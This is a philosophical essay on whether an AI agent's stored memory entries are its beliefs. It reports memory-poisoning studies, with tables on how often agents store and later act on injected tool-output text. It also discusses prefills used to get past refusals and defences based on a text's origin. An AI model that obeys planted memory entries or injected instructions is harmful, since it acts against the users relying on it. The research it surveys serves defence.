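A shared store can mislead an agent even if every contributor is honest and accurate. If Ingo writes "I am allergic to penicillin", Otto may wrongly take it to be about himself. An entry such as "the user prefers short answers" may be true of the person who said it but not of the agent's next user. ShareMem, the system in *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), shares memory between users but separates reusable experience from individual preferences. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments with synthetic users in which a search of a pooled store returned another user's entries. Dividing the store, filtering entries by owner, or checking who owns the returned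 entries could each prevent this.

Origin matters in these cases because it helps determine whom an entry is about, which an origin-blind functionalist can accept.

### Altering a store and inducing a note

An outsider can get a sentence into an agent's memory by changing the store or by getting the agent to write the sentence itself. In the MemoryDojo notation, someone who changes the store replaces $M_{t-1}$ with an altered version $M'_{t-1}$ before session $t$ begins, so that the agent retrieves

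$$c_t = \rho(M'_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The outsider is both the source and the writer of an inserted entry, and the agent first reads it when it retrieves it.

To induce a note, the outsider puts text where the agent will read it while working. If $o$ is the normal output of a tool and $p$ the outsider's text, the agent receives the two joined together:

$$\tilde{o} = o \parallel p$$

The session record $\tilde{\tau}_t$ now includes $p$, and the ordinary write step produces the new store:

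$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tilde{\tau}_t)$$

The agent's own software writes the entry, often in new words, so the outsider never edits the store directly. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) calls it "memory laundering" when summarising transforms outside content that the agent later reuses. The resulting note may look like the agent's own conclusion.

Whether the agent endorsed such a note depends partly on why it was writing. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four channels by what starts the write and what determines the content:

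- Explicit instruction: text that the agent reads tells it to store something, and it stores what the text says without further reasoning.
- Standing policy: the system prompt tells the agent to save relevant or useful information, and the model judges what qualifies.
- Compaction: when the context window fills up or a session ends, the model condenses the history into the store.
- Experience to procedure: after finishing a task, the agent decides that what it did is worth reusing and writes it up as a set of steps.

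The agent writes the entry in all four cases, but it probably doesn't always accept the content as true. When it follows an explicit instruction, it is close to taking dictation. Under a standing policy, the model judges what to save, though perhaps more for usefulness than for truth, and in compaction it likewise keeps what seems important. The case that the agent endorses what it writes is strongest for a procedure, because it has just carried out the steps. Even then, finishing without an error doesn't show that every step was necessary or safe. Dash and colleagues warn that an agent that refines its own procedures can treat each trouble-free run as confirmation of a step that an outsider inserted.

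### How the views apply to forged and induced entries

If an outsider edits the store directly, the past-endorsement condition excludes the entry at first, because the agent has had no chance to accept it. The condition becomes awkward once the agent has used the entry for months. The agent may have accepted the entry at every reading, but the entry is still in the store because of the outsider's edit, so on a strict reading of the condition it never becomes a standing belief.

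If the agent wrote the note after reading the outsider's text, whether it meets the condition depends on whether it accepted the claim or merely recorded it. If the text deceived the agent, and the agent saved the claim because it thought it was true, it meets both parts of the condition. That result is sensible, since people believe the lies that deceive them. But it means that an outsider can give the agent a standing belief by tricking it into typing a sentence, but not by typing the same sentence into the file directly. The two files could be identical, and the agents would then be equally likely to act on them.

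Theories of authenticity can allow that the agent believes the entry in both cases and ask whether the belief is its own. A direct edit bypasses the agent's judgement, which counts against the belief being its own if the agent can't give it up. Deception usually works through the agent's judgement, as it does with Mele's defrauded investor. Compaction is harder to classify, because the model processes the text but nobody has asked it whether the claim is true. Whether these theories count a belief as the agent's own therefore depends on how much the agent assessed the claim when it wrote the note, and the store may not record that. Oddly, an agent that copies everything without thinking might own fewer of its false beliefs than a careful agent that a skilled liar has deceived.

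Origin-blind functionalism treats the two cases alike, since only the agent's reliance on the entry matters. An uncomfortable consequence is that believers can have little to do with what they come to believe. If one person forges the address in Otto's notebook while he sleeps and another corrects it before he wakes, then on this view Otto's belief has changed twice. A defender can reply that a surgeon who altered Inga's memory and reversed the operation before she woke would also have changed her belief twice. This reply is consistent, but it will persuade only people who already accept that Inga would believe the altered address.

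An outsider often adds a line without removing the old ones. A file might then contain both the agent's own finding that the tests run without Redis and a stranger's statement that they need it. If the agent sometimes follows one and sometimes the other, neither functions as a settled belief. On the origin-blind view, which one the agent believes depends on how it uses them, so we can't know in advance.

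### How often agents act on inserted entries

Security researchers have measured part of this use by studying memory poisoning, in which an outsider gets harmful content into an agent's memory so that it affects the agent's later behaviour. Three 2026 studies followed such content from the session in which the agent first read it to later sessions.

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 test cases covering seven kinds of work, such as email, web browsing and running code. In each case the agent did a task that exposed it to the planted content, and a language model then judged whether the agent had stored the intended instruction or a paraphrase of it. If it had, the researchers made a related request in a new session and checked whether the response reflected the stored instruction. They tested two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B.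 The second figure for each agent is a percentage of the cases in which it stored the content.

| Kind of planted content | OpenClaw stored it | OpenClaw then followed it | Hermes stored it | Hermes then followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate instruction to save | 18.25 | 44.23 | 42.67 | 86.33 |
| Conditional instruction to save | 67.89 | 13.79 | 76.00 | 92.76 |
| Content that survives compaction | 45.10 | 11.31 | 85.17 | 69.86 |
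| False fact | 8.33 | 5.93 | 64.50 | 42.12 |
| False record of a past task | 31.67 | 11.72 | 73.33 | 35.45 |
| Step in a saved procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.33 | 61.67 |

Multiplying the two rates for each kind of content and averaging the results gives an end-to-end success rate of about 5 per cent for OpenClaw and 43 per cent for Hermes. Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to design. Hermes saves more freely than OpenClaw and puts its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw looks in its memory only when the agent calls a search tool. This explanation fits the results, but a comparison of only two systems using one model can't isolate the effect of each design choice.

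Anyone who wants an agent's notes to count as beliefs faces a difficulty, because making those notes as constantly available and as readily trusted as Otto's notebook also gives more influence to a sentence inserted by a stranger.

In many of the tests, the researchers put the planted content in a labelled block and told the agent to treat it as untrusted external data. Agents sometimes saved it anyway, which is further reason not to treat saving a sentence as proof that the agent considered and accepted it.

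Yang and colleagues used MemoryDojo to compare memory systems over longer periods. They built 155 sequences of tasks covering office work, travel, banking and the messaging program Slack. An outsider's text appeared once, in the output of one tool, and the agent then continued with ordinary tasks. The main experiments used the model GPT-5.6-Luna with five memory systems. The researchers first tried plain versions of the text, then versions that another model had revised to affect later tasks more.

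The table covers the 93 sequences that stayed within one area. For each version, it shows how often the agent did what the outsider wanted, both in the session where it first read the text and in later sessions where it retrieved the text from memory.

| Memory system | Plain text, first read | Plain text, retrieved later | Revised text, first read | Revised text, retrieved later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
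| A-MEM | 25.27 | 23.39 | 19.35 | 47.13 |
| Graphiti | 23.12 | 23.21 | 4.30 | 30.41 |
| Letta | 24.19 | 23.59 | 25.81 | 64.06 |
| Mem0 | 20.97 | 13.93 | 9.68 | 29.33 |
| Memora | 23.12 | 23.65 | 24.73 | 32.07 |

With four of the systems, agents followed the plain text about as often from memory as on first reading, and with Mem0 they followed it less often. If they automatically trusted whatever was in their own memory, we might expect them to follow it more often once it was there. The revised text had more effect from memory than on first reading in all five systems. But the revision process selected it for its effect on later tasks, so this doesn't show that storage by itself makes agents trust a text more. Both versions came from an outsider, so the difference between them is due to wording, not origin.

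An agent that uses an inserted entry can also write new entries as a result. With A-MEM and the plain text, about 40 per cent of the sessions that retrieved the outsider's content retrieved at least one entry that a later session had written or rewritten. Some of these entries may accurately record what the agent did. If a stranger's sentence leads an agent to start Redis before its tests, the agent can truthfully note that it started Redis and that the tests passed. The agent is the source of that note, but it wrote the note partly because of the stranger's sentence.

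Inserted entries had less influence when the store was already well filled. In another set of sequences, the researchers first loaded each store with about 48 harmless conversations. Letta's agents then never did what the outsider wanted in a later session. Memora's agents did so at least once in 45.16 per cent of runs, but on only 5.32 per cent of the later tasks.

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) studied assistants that handle email and calendars. They adapted five existing memory designs, combined each with four models, and gave every agent a simulated working week to remember. They then tried planting content in 16 scenarios, running each five times. On average, the agents stored the planted content about 98 per cent of the time and acted on it about 60 per cent of the time.

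The higher rate of action in Torres and colleagues' study is probably due to their choice of requests. They matched the later request to the planted entry, whereas Yang and colleagues used an ordinary sequence of tasks, many of which may have given the agent no occasion to use the entry. If an agent ignores an entry about invoices while booking a flight, that doesn't show it rejected the entry.

Of the five designs, ExpeL acted on the planted content least often, between 28 and 63 per cent of the time depending on the model. Torres and colleagues explain that ExpeL treats its memories as examples of how past tasks went, not as authoritative facts. This supports the functionalist's emphasis on role, since the same kind of content had less influence in a system that used its memory differently. General caution doesn't explain the result, because ExpeL followed a standard set of openly worded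 malicious commands 92 per cent of the time, while most of the other designs almost never did.

### Following an entry without believing it

These experiments show that inserted entries can influence what agents do, sometimes long after the original text has left the context window. Torres and colleagues describe the agent as "believing the memory to be trusted", but none of the three studies was designed to test whether agents believe the entries.

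Many of the planted entries were instructions, and following an instruction is different from believing a claim. A new employee may follow a memo's instruction to copy a manager into all her emails without having any opinion about whether it is a good idea. MPBench and MemoryDojo count an attack as successful when the agent does what the outsider wanted, so an agent that merely obeys scores the same as one that has accepted a false claim.

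False facts are better evidence of belief. Suppose an agent's memory contains the wrong email address for a colleague, and the agent uses that address when a user asks it to write to her. This is much like Twin Otto walking to 51st Street. Torres and colleagues concentrated on content that described false facts or made polite requests, so at least some of their results are of this kind. But Slocum and colleagues tested trained-in facts more strictly, partly by checking whether they affected tasks that didn't mention them. An equivalent test here would be whether the agent also changed the colleague's entry in a contact list to match, or warned the user that mail to her old address might not arrive.

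The studies also didn't compare how much an agent relied on the same sentence when it was the agent's own finding and when an outsider had inserted it, which is the comparison that matters most to the question of origin. A 60 per cent rate of action on inserted entries might be lower than the rate for the agent's own notes, or about the same. The results therefore show that an inserted entry can play part of the role of a belief, but not that it plays the same role as an entry recording the agent's own finding.

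### Does tampering wrong the person who relies on the store?

Clark and Chalmers suggest at the end of their paper that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes be as serious, morally, as interfering with the person. Carter and Palermos (2016), in *Is Having Your Computer Compromised a Personal Assault?*, turn this into an argument:

1. Intentionally harming a part of a person that is responsible for her mental or other faculties is personal assault.
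2. Outside devices can be part of what makes up her mental faculties if they are suitably integrated with the rest of her thinking.
3. So intentionally compromising such a device is plausibly personal assault.

They say this idea deserves serious consideration but don't claim to have established it. In one of their examples, a hacker's program ruins two laptops. One is new, and the other belongs to someone who has spent two years arranging its folders, shortcuts and settings to suit the way he thinks. On their view, only the second owner is a victim of assault, because his laptop had become part of his thinking.

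This argument requires the device to be part of a faculty, which Carter and Palermos think takes continuous interaction in both directions. It doesn't require the owner to have endorsed what was on the laptop. They deny that a shopping list, or a friend's phone number on a SIM card, becomes part of someone's mind just because she stored it. Otto's notebook might qualify because he constantly reads it and adds to it, but accepting a particular entry would not be enough.

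Tampering can wrong Otto even if it leaves every entry he endorsed untouched. Suppose one forger has already changed the museum's address to 51st Street, and a second changes it to 49th. The second forger destroys an entry that Otto never endorsed and may never have read, yet wrongs him in much the same way as the first. Someone who adds a false line on a blank page destroys nothing but may still send him to the wrong place. In all these cases, Otto relies on the notebook.

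Ownership of the entries may matter more to privacy. In *From Extended Personality to Extended Minds*, Chatterjee distinguishes interfering with an object that extends someone's mind from accessing or using the information in it without permission. She compares the interference to a bodily violation and treats the information as effectively the contents of the person's mind. A snoop who reads a page Otto wrote learns what he thinks, but a snoop who reads a page that a forger added last night learns only what Otto would come to think if he read it.

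Ruiz Rivera (2026), in *Personal assault, property damage, and the hypothesis of extended cognition*, doubts that the idea of extended assault adds anything to ethics. Either it only renames the damage, or it rests on the false assumption that the right against assault gives stronger protection than the right against property damage. People's reliance on what was altered can explain much of the wrong without any claim about where the mind ends. Someone who turns a road sign around wrongs the drivers who rely on it, even though the sign isn't part of their minds. Tampering with Otto's notebook is worse because he can't check it against his memory.

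The same reasoning applies to people who depend on an AI agent. An outsider who plants a false address in the agent's store wrongs the user whose letters go to the wrong place, whether or not the agent believes the address. It doesn't follow that the outsider also wrongs the agent, because Carter and Palermos's argument is about persons, and an agent might have beliefs without being something that anyone can wrong.

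## Can an agent tell its own notes from inserted ones?

Suppose an agent could always tell which lines in its memory came from someone else, and tested each of them before relying on it. A stranger's sentence about Redis would then play a different role from the agent's own note with the same words. Because of that difference, a functionalist who ignores origin would deny that the agent believed the stranger's sentence before testing it. Someone who requires past endorsement would also deny it, because the agent had not yet endorsed the sentence. The two would disagree only about inserted entries that the agent failed to spot.

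How often they disagree therefore depends partly on how well agents can judge an entry's origin and partly on what agents do with that judgement. Otto might know that his brother wrote an entry and still rely on it, and an agent that recognises a user's words may trust them completely. An entry's origin becomes part of its role only if it changes how the agent treats the entry.

### How people judge where a memory came from

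People have a similar problem with their own memories. Someone may remember that a restaurant has closed but not whether a friend told her or she walked past it herself. "Source Monitoring", a 1993 review by Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay, sets out the standard account of how people decide where a memory came from. On this account, they infer the source from qualities such as how much sensory detail the memory has, whether it includes a time and place, and whether it preserves any of the thinking that produced it. They have to infer it because a memory doesn't usually carry a label that names its source.

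Memories of things people saw tend to have more sensory detail than memories of things they imagined, which tend to include more of the mental effort of imagining them. People usually judge a memory's source quickly, but they can also reason about it. For example, someone might conclude that a friend told her about a restaurant because she hasn't been to that part of town for months. People make mistakes when a memory from one source has the qualities typical of another, as when someone imagines an event so vividly that it later seems real.

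A sentence in a notebook has few of these qualities. Otto can check the handwriting and consider whether the entry sounds like him, but a good forger can imitate both. An agent that opens its notes as a plain text file in a new session has no handwriting to check, only the wording, the content and any records somebody kept.

### Reversed answers on people's own questionnaires

Psychologists have tested how well people recognise their own written answers. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. About half rated general principles, and the others rated statements on current issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

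The questionnaire used a magic trick to reverse some statements after participants had rated them. A lightly glued slip of paper on the first page carried the original statements and covered the reversed versions. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off. When they turned back to the page, their ratings were beside statements that meant the opposite. The researchers then asked them to read out and explain three of their answers, including two to reversed statements.

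Participants corrected 44.4 per cent of the reversals of principles and 50.0 per cent of the reversals of current issues, including any they reported only after the researchers explained the trick. 69 per cent of participants accepted at least one reversed answer. Independent raters who did not know the participants' original ratings read what they had said, and agreed that 53 per cent of participants had argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once.

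Participants cared about at least some of these opinions. The reversals they missed had moved their position by an average of 4.4 points on the scale. Even when people had originally chosen 1 or 9, they missed the reversal 31.4 per cent of the time. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing.

Psychologists call this choice blindness. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) report in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that researchers have found it in various domains, and that people often make up reasons for choices they never made. Hall and colleagues suggest that some of the reversed opinions might have lasted if nobody had told the participants about the trick. So altering a record of what someone believes could give her a new belief.

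Even the participants who corrected an answer hardly ever realised that somebody had changed it. They usually said they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. *Self-delivered misinformation*, which combined choice blindness with research on how misinformation affects memory, reports the same pattern. Its 54 participants corrected 61 per cent of the 161 answers the researchers had altered, but only eight suspected manipulation, five of them only afterwards.

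An agent can notice that an entry is wrong without noticing that somebody else wrote it. For example, it might find that its tests pass without Redis, delete an inserted line saying that they need it, and assume that it had written the line by mistake in an earlier session. It would treat a false note of its own in the same way, so the correction would not show that origin affected how it used the entry.

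*Depolarizing American voters* suggests that people accept answers they didn't give because they infer, probably without being aware of it, that the answers must be their real opinions. They filled in the form themselves, and it seems unlikely that they made several large errors. Participants corrected only 12 per cent of the changes in an experiment that used a magic trick, and 41 per cent in one with a less mysterious procedure. Perhaps the second procedure made it easier to believe that something had gone wrong, although the experiments also differed in other ways, such as whether people explained their answers aloud or in writing.

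An agent can make the same inference when its instructions describe a file as its own notes. If it has no reason to think anyone else can write to the file, the most likely explanation for any line is that an earlier session wrote it. An agent that knows outsiders can influence its memory has less reason to assume this. An agent's success at spotting insertions may therefore depend as much on what its developer tells it about its memory as on any ability to recognise its own work.

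### Putting a word in a model's mouth

Someone can trick a language model in a similar way by writing part of its answer. This text is called a prefill, and the model continues from it as though it had written the words itself. People sometimes use prefills to get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, so it can be useful for a model to detect them.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether several of Anthropic's Claude models could tell their own answers from inserted ones. Each model read a sentence and had to name the word that came to mind. Lindsey replaced the model's answer with a randomly chosen word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The models typically said, correctly, that it was an accident.

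A model could judge whether a sentence is its own by rereading it and estimating what it would have said. Or it could draw on what it computed before the sentence appeared, including its prediction of the next word. To test whether those earlier computations mattered, Lindsey changed them without changing the text.

At each layer of a model, a list of numbers represents what the model is processing at each point in the text. Lindsey recorded these numbers when a model was about to talk about bread, and subtracted their average across many other words. The result, $v$, is an approximate pattern for the concept of bread. Lindsey then added the pattern to the model's activity, $h$, while it was reading the original sentence, before the planted answer:

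$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. Inserting the pattern at that earlier point made Claude Opus 4.1 more likely to say that it had meant "bread", which should not happen if the model relied only on the words in its context. The model also invented reasons for having thought of the word, much as people in the questionnaire experiments defended answers they never gave. In one example, it withdrew its explanation because it found it too odd.

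Lindsey repeated the test with 50 random pairs of sentences and words, and another model judged whether each reply disavowed the word. As a control, Lindsey planted the pattern for an unrelated word, to check that the effect did not come from disturbing the model in general. Planting the right pattern after the answer, while the model read the question about that answer, had no similar effect. The drop in disavowals was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, but many of the other models showed it to some degree.

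This is good evidence that some models use a record of what they were about to output, as well as the finished text. The mechanism may be quite narrow, though. Lindsey suggests that a circuit comparing the answer with the model's earlier prediction could be enough. The study also used few prompts, and planting patterns in a model's activity creates a situation that never occurs in normal use.

Other experiments in the study suggest that such self-monitoring is unreliable. When Lindsey told models that a thought might have been planted in their activity and asked whether they noticed one, the best two succeeded about 20 per cent of the time under the most favourable settings. When Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, two of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the planted concept. An agent reading its memory is usually closer to the second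 case, because nobody has told it to look for a planted entry.

A random word after an unrelated sentence is easier to spot than a reversed opinion on a questionnaire, which looks like something a reasonable person might have said. We therefore can't conclude that models are better than people at recognising their own answers. An inserted sentence about Redis in a programming project's notes is more like the reversed opinion.

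A bigger obstacle to applying the result to stored notes is that the record Lindsey altered consisted of computations from earlier in the same conversation. When a later session loads a note, the model gets its words but none of the activity that produced them. It can judge whether it would have written such a sentence, but it can't check the sentence against what it was about to write at the time. The method could help only in the session in which the agent wrote the note. The agent usually has a simpler way to check there, because the conversation in which it saved the note may still be in its context window.

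### Recognising one's own style

A model might still recognise a note by how it is written. Lindsey's review of this research describes a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues, who found that language models had some ability to distinguish their own text from text by people or other models, and became very good at it with extra training. Models that were better at recognising their own text also tended to prefer it.

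Other results are less clear. According to Lindsey, Laine and colleagues found that only some models recognised their own earlier text more often than chance. Davidson and colleagues used different prompts and found no consistent self-recognition. Their models picked the answer that seemed best, whoever had written it. An agent that judged its notes this way would accept well-written forgeries as its own and reject notes it had written badly.

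Even perfect recognition of style would identify only who wrote a note. If an agent reads a claim on a stranger's web page and saves it in its own words, the note will be in the agent's style, and the agent could wrongly infer that it had discovered the fact itself. Conversely, if the agent saved a user's exact words after checking that they were true, the note would look foreign even though the agent had accepted the claim.

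Style also identifies a model better than it identifies an agent. An attacker can use the same model to write a false note, and a developer can use it to write a handbook. After an upgrade, the old model's notes may not match the new model's style, even though they belong to the same project. A short, ordinary sentence such as "the API tests need a local Redis instance" also contains very little stylistic evidence of who wrote it.

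If the preference that Panickssery and colleagues observed arises because models trust a text more when they recognise their own style, then apparent origin already affects how an agent uses the entries in its memory. The association between recognition and preference isn't enough to establish this, since some other property of the text, such as being easier for the model to predict, might explain both.

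### Telling notes apart in a later session

Neither the planted-word experiment nor the research on style tests whether an agent can identify an inserted line in its own memory store. The experiments on memory poisoning don't show this either, because an agent that acts on a planted entry may have failed to notice where the entry came from, or may have noticed and relied on it anyway.

Researchers could test this directly using the design of the questionnaire experiments. They would have an agent investigate a project and save its findings, then reverse some of its notes, changing "the tests need Redis" to "the tests don't need Redis", for example, and add sentences of their own in the same style. In a new session, they would ask the agent which lines it had written and which facts it had found out for itself, since the two can differ. They would also need to watch how it used each line in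 ordinary work, because an agent that can identify its own notes when asked may never consider their origin otherwise.

If the agent did badly, that might be because the text contained no clues, as with the two identical Redis notes. In practice, an agent would have to depend on surrounding records, which are easily lost. Claude Code keeps transcripts of past sessions, which could show how a note came about. But according to Anthropic, it deletes old transcripts after a set period and keeps memory files until somebody edits or deletes them, so a note can remain after the best evidence of its origin is gone.

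A record of an entry's origin can also exist where the model doesn't see it. Suppose a colleague adds a line to a CLAUDE.md file and explains in a separate HTML comment that it came from an online forum. Claude Code removes such comments before loading the file, to save space in the context window. Claude then gets the line without the explanation, although it would see both if it opened the file with its reading tool.

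Even a fairly accurate detector would make many mistakes if insertions were rare. Imagine that one entry in 100 comes from an outsider and the rest are the agent's own notes. A detector flags 90 per cent of the outsider's entries and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the agent's. If $I$ means that an entry is inserted and $F$ that the detector flags it, then

$$P(I \mid F) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.15$$

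About 85 per cent of the flagged entries would be the agent's own, so if it deleted them all, it would lose more than five good notes for each insertion it removed. It would make more sense for the agent to test flagged entries, or to rely on them only when little was at stake. The agent would then use an entry differently depending on where it seemed to come from, even when the agent's suspicion was wrong.

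### Trusting an entry and owning it

Developers can build checks on origin into the software around a model instead of relying on the model to judge it. For example, Claude Code requires the user's approval before a project's instruction file can import text from outside the working directory. If the user refuses, the imports stay disabled and the approval prompt doesn't appear again. The user's personal instruction files are normally exempt because Anthropic regards them as "files you wrote yourself".

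This check uses a file's location as evidence of who controls it, which can be misleading. For example, a project file might import the user's preferences from their home directory, and the user would then have to approve text they wrote. A personal file might contain a paragraph the user copied from a stranger's blog, but the file's imports would still load without asking for the user's approval.

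A note's location doesn't prove that Claude wrote it, either. A project's settings can specify the auto memory directory, so someone else's project could in principle direct Claude to notes it never wrote. Claude Code applies a trust rule to such settings. If the user has also blocked reading outside the working directory, Claude Code won't load notes from a directory chosen by the project's shared settings or save them there.

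These precautions are sensible, but they concern risk rather than belief. In Cowork, a way of using Claude on the desktop, Claude Code skips imports from outside the session's working directory, even when they come from the user's personal file. The user may have written the same words in both settings. Anthropic has a reason to load them in only one, but the difference doesn't show who believes them.

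Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have, also makes trust depend on where text comes from. Under it, Claude should give weight to instructions from its "principals", namely Anthropic, the operators who build products with Claude, and users. Documents, search results and tool outputs are "conversational inputs", and Claude should treat instructions in them as information, not as commands it must follow. Claude should also consider how reliable the source is. It might reasonably trust an established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but be sceptical of a low-quality website.

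Having the authority to give instructions is different from being a reliable source of facts. Suppose a web page states that the API tests need Redis and includes an instruction to delete the old test logs. Claude shouldn't treat that instruction as an order, but it can check the claim about Redis and come to believe it.

Text written by Claude doesn't automatically have authority. When one Claude agent hands part of a job to another, Anthropic wants the first agent to treat the result as a conversational input, even though the same model may have produced it. On a literal reading, a memory file that Claude opens with a tool would also be a conversational input, whoever wrote it. This is a reasonable way to decide which instructions to obey, but it would work badly as a test of what to believe, because it would put the agent's own discovery in the same category as a stranger's email.

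The right amount of caution can also vary when origin stays the same. If part of a user's message is presented as coming from the operator, Anthropic wants Claude to be wary of giving it more authority than the user has. Claude can be less wary if following the text would only make its behaviour safer. The same reasoning could apply to a memory entry of unknown origin. "Ask before deleting files" is fairly safe to follow even if an outsider wrote it, while "the user has approved all deletions" could do great damage. The difference is in how much harm wrongly trusting each entry could do, which has no obvious connection with whether either is the agent's own belief.

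People can also trust a source more than they trust themselves. A man who knows he always underestimates journey times may trust his wife's estimate more than his own. But however reliable she is, her estimate isn't his belief before he hears it, and he may still have a hunch that he will arrive by noon even though he knows not to plan around it. An agent could likewise have good reason to trust a maintainer's handbook more than a guess in its own notes. If trustworthiness decided which beliefs were the agent's own, a handbook page it had never read would be more its own than a guess it had made itself.

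Origin also stops mattering as evidence once better evidence arrives. Let $C$ be the claim that the tests need Redis, $O$ the origin of the entry, and $T$ the result of a careful test with and without Redis. If the test is good enough, then

$$P(C \mid T, O) \approx P(C \mid T)$$

After running it, the agent would learn almost nothing more about Redis by finding out who supplied the line. A guess from an earlier session and a stranger's claim are now equally well supported. The past-endorsement condition still separates them because it depends on whether the agent accepted the claim before the line went into the store, which no later test can change.
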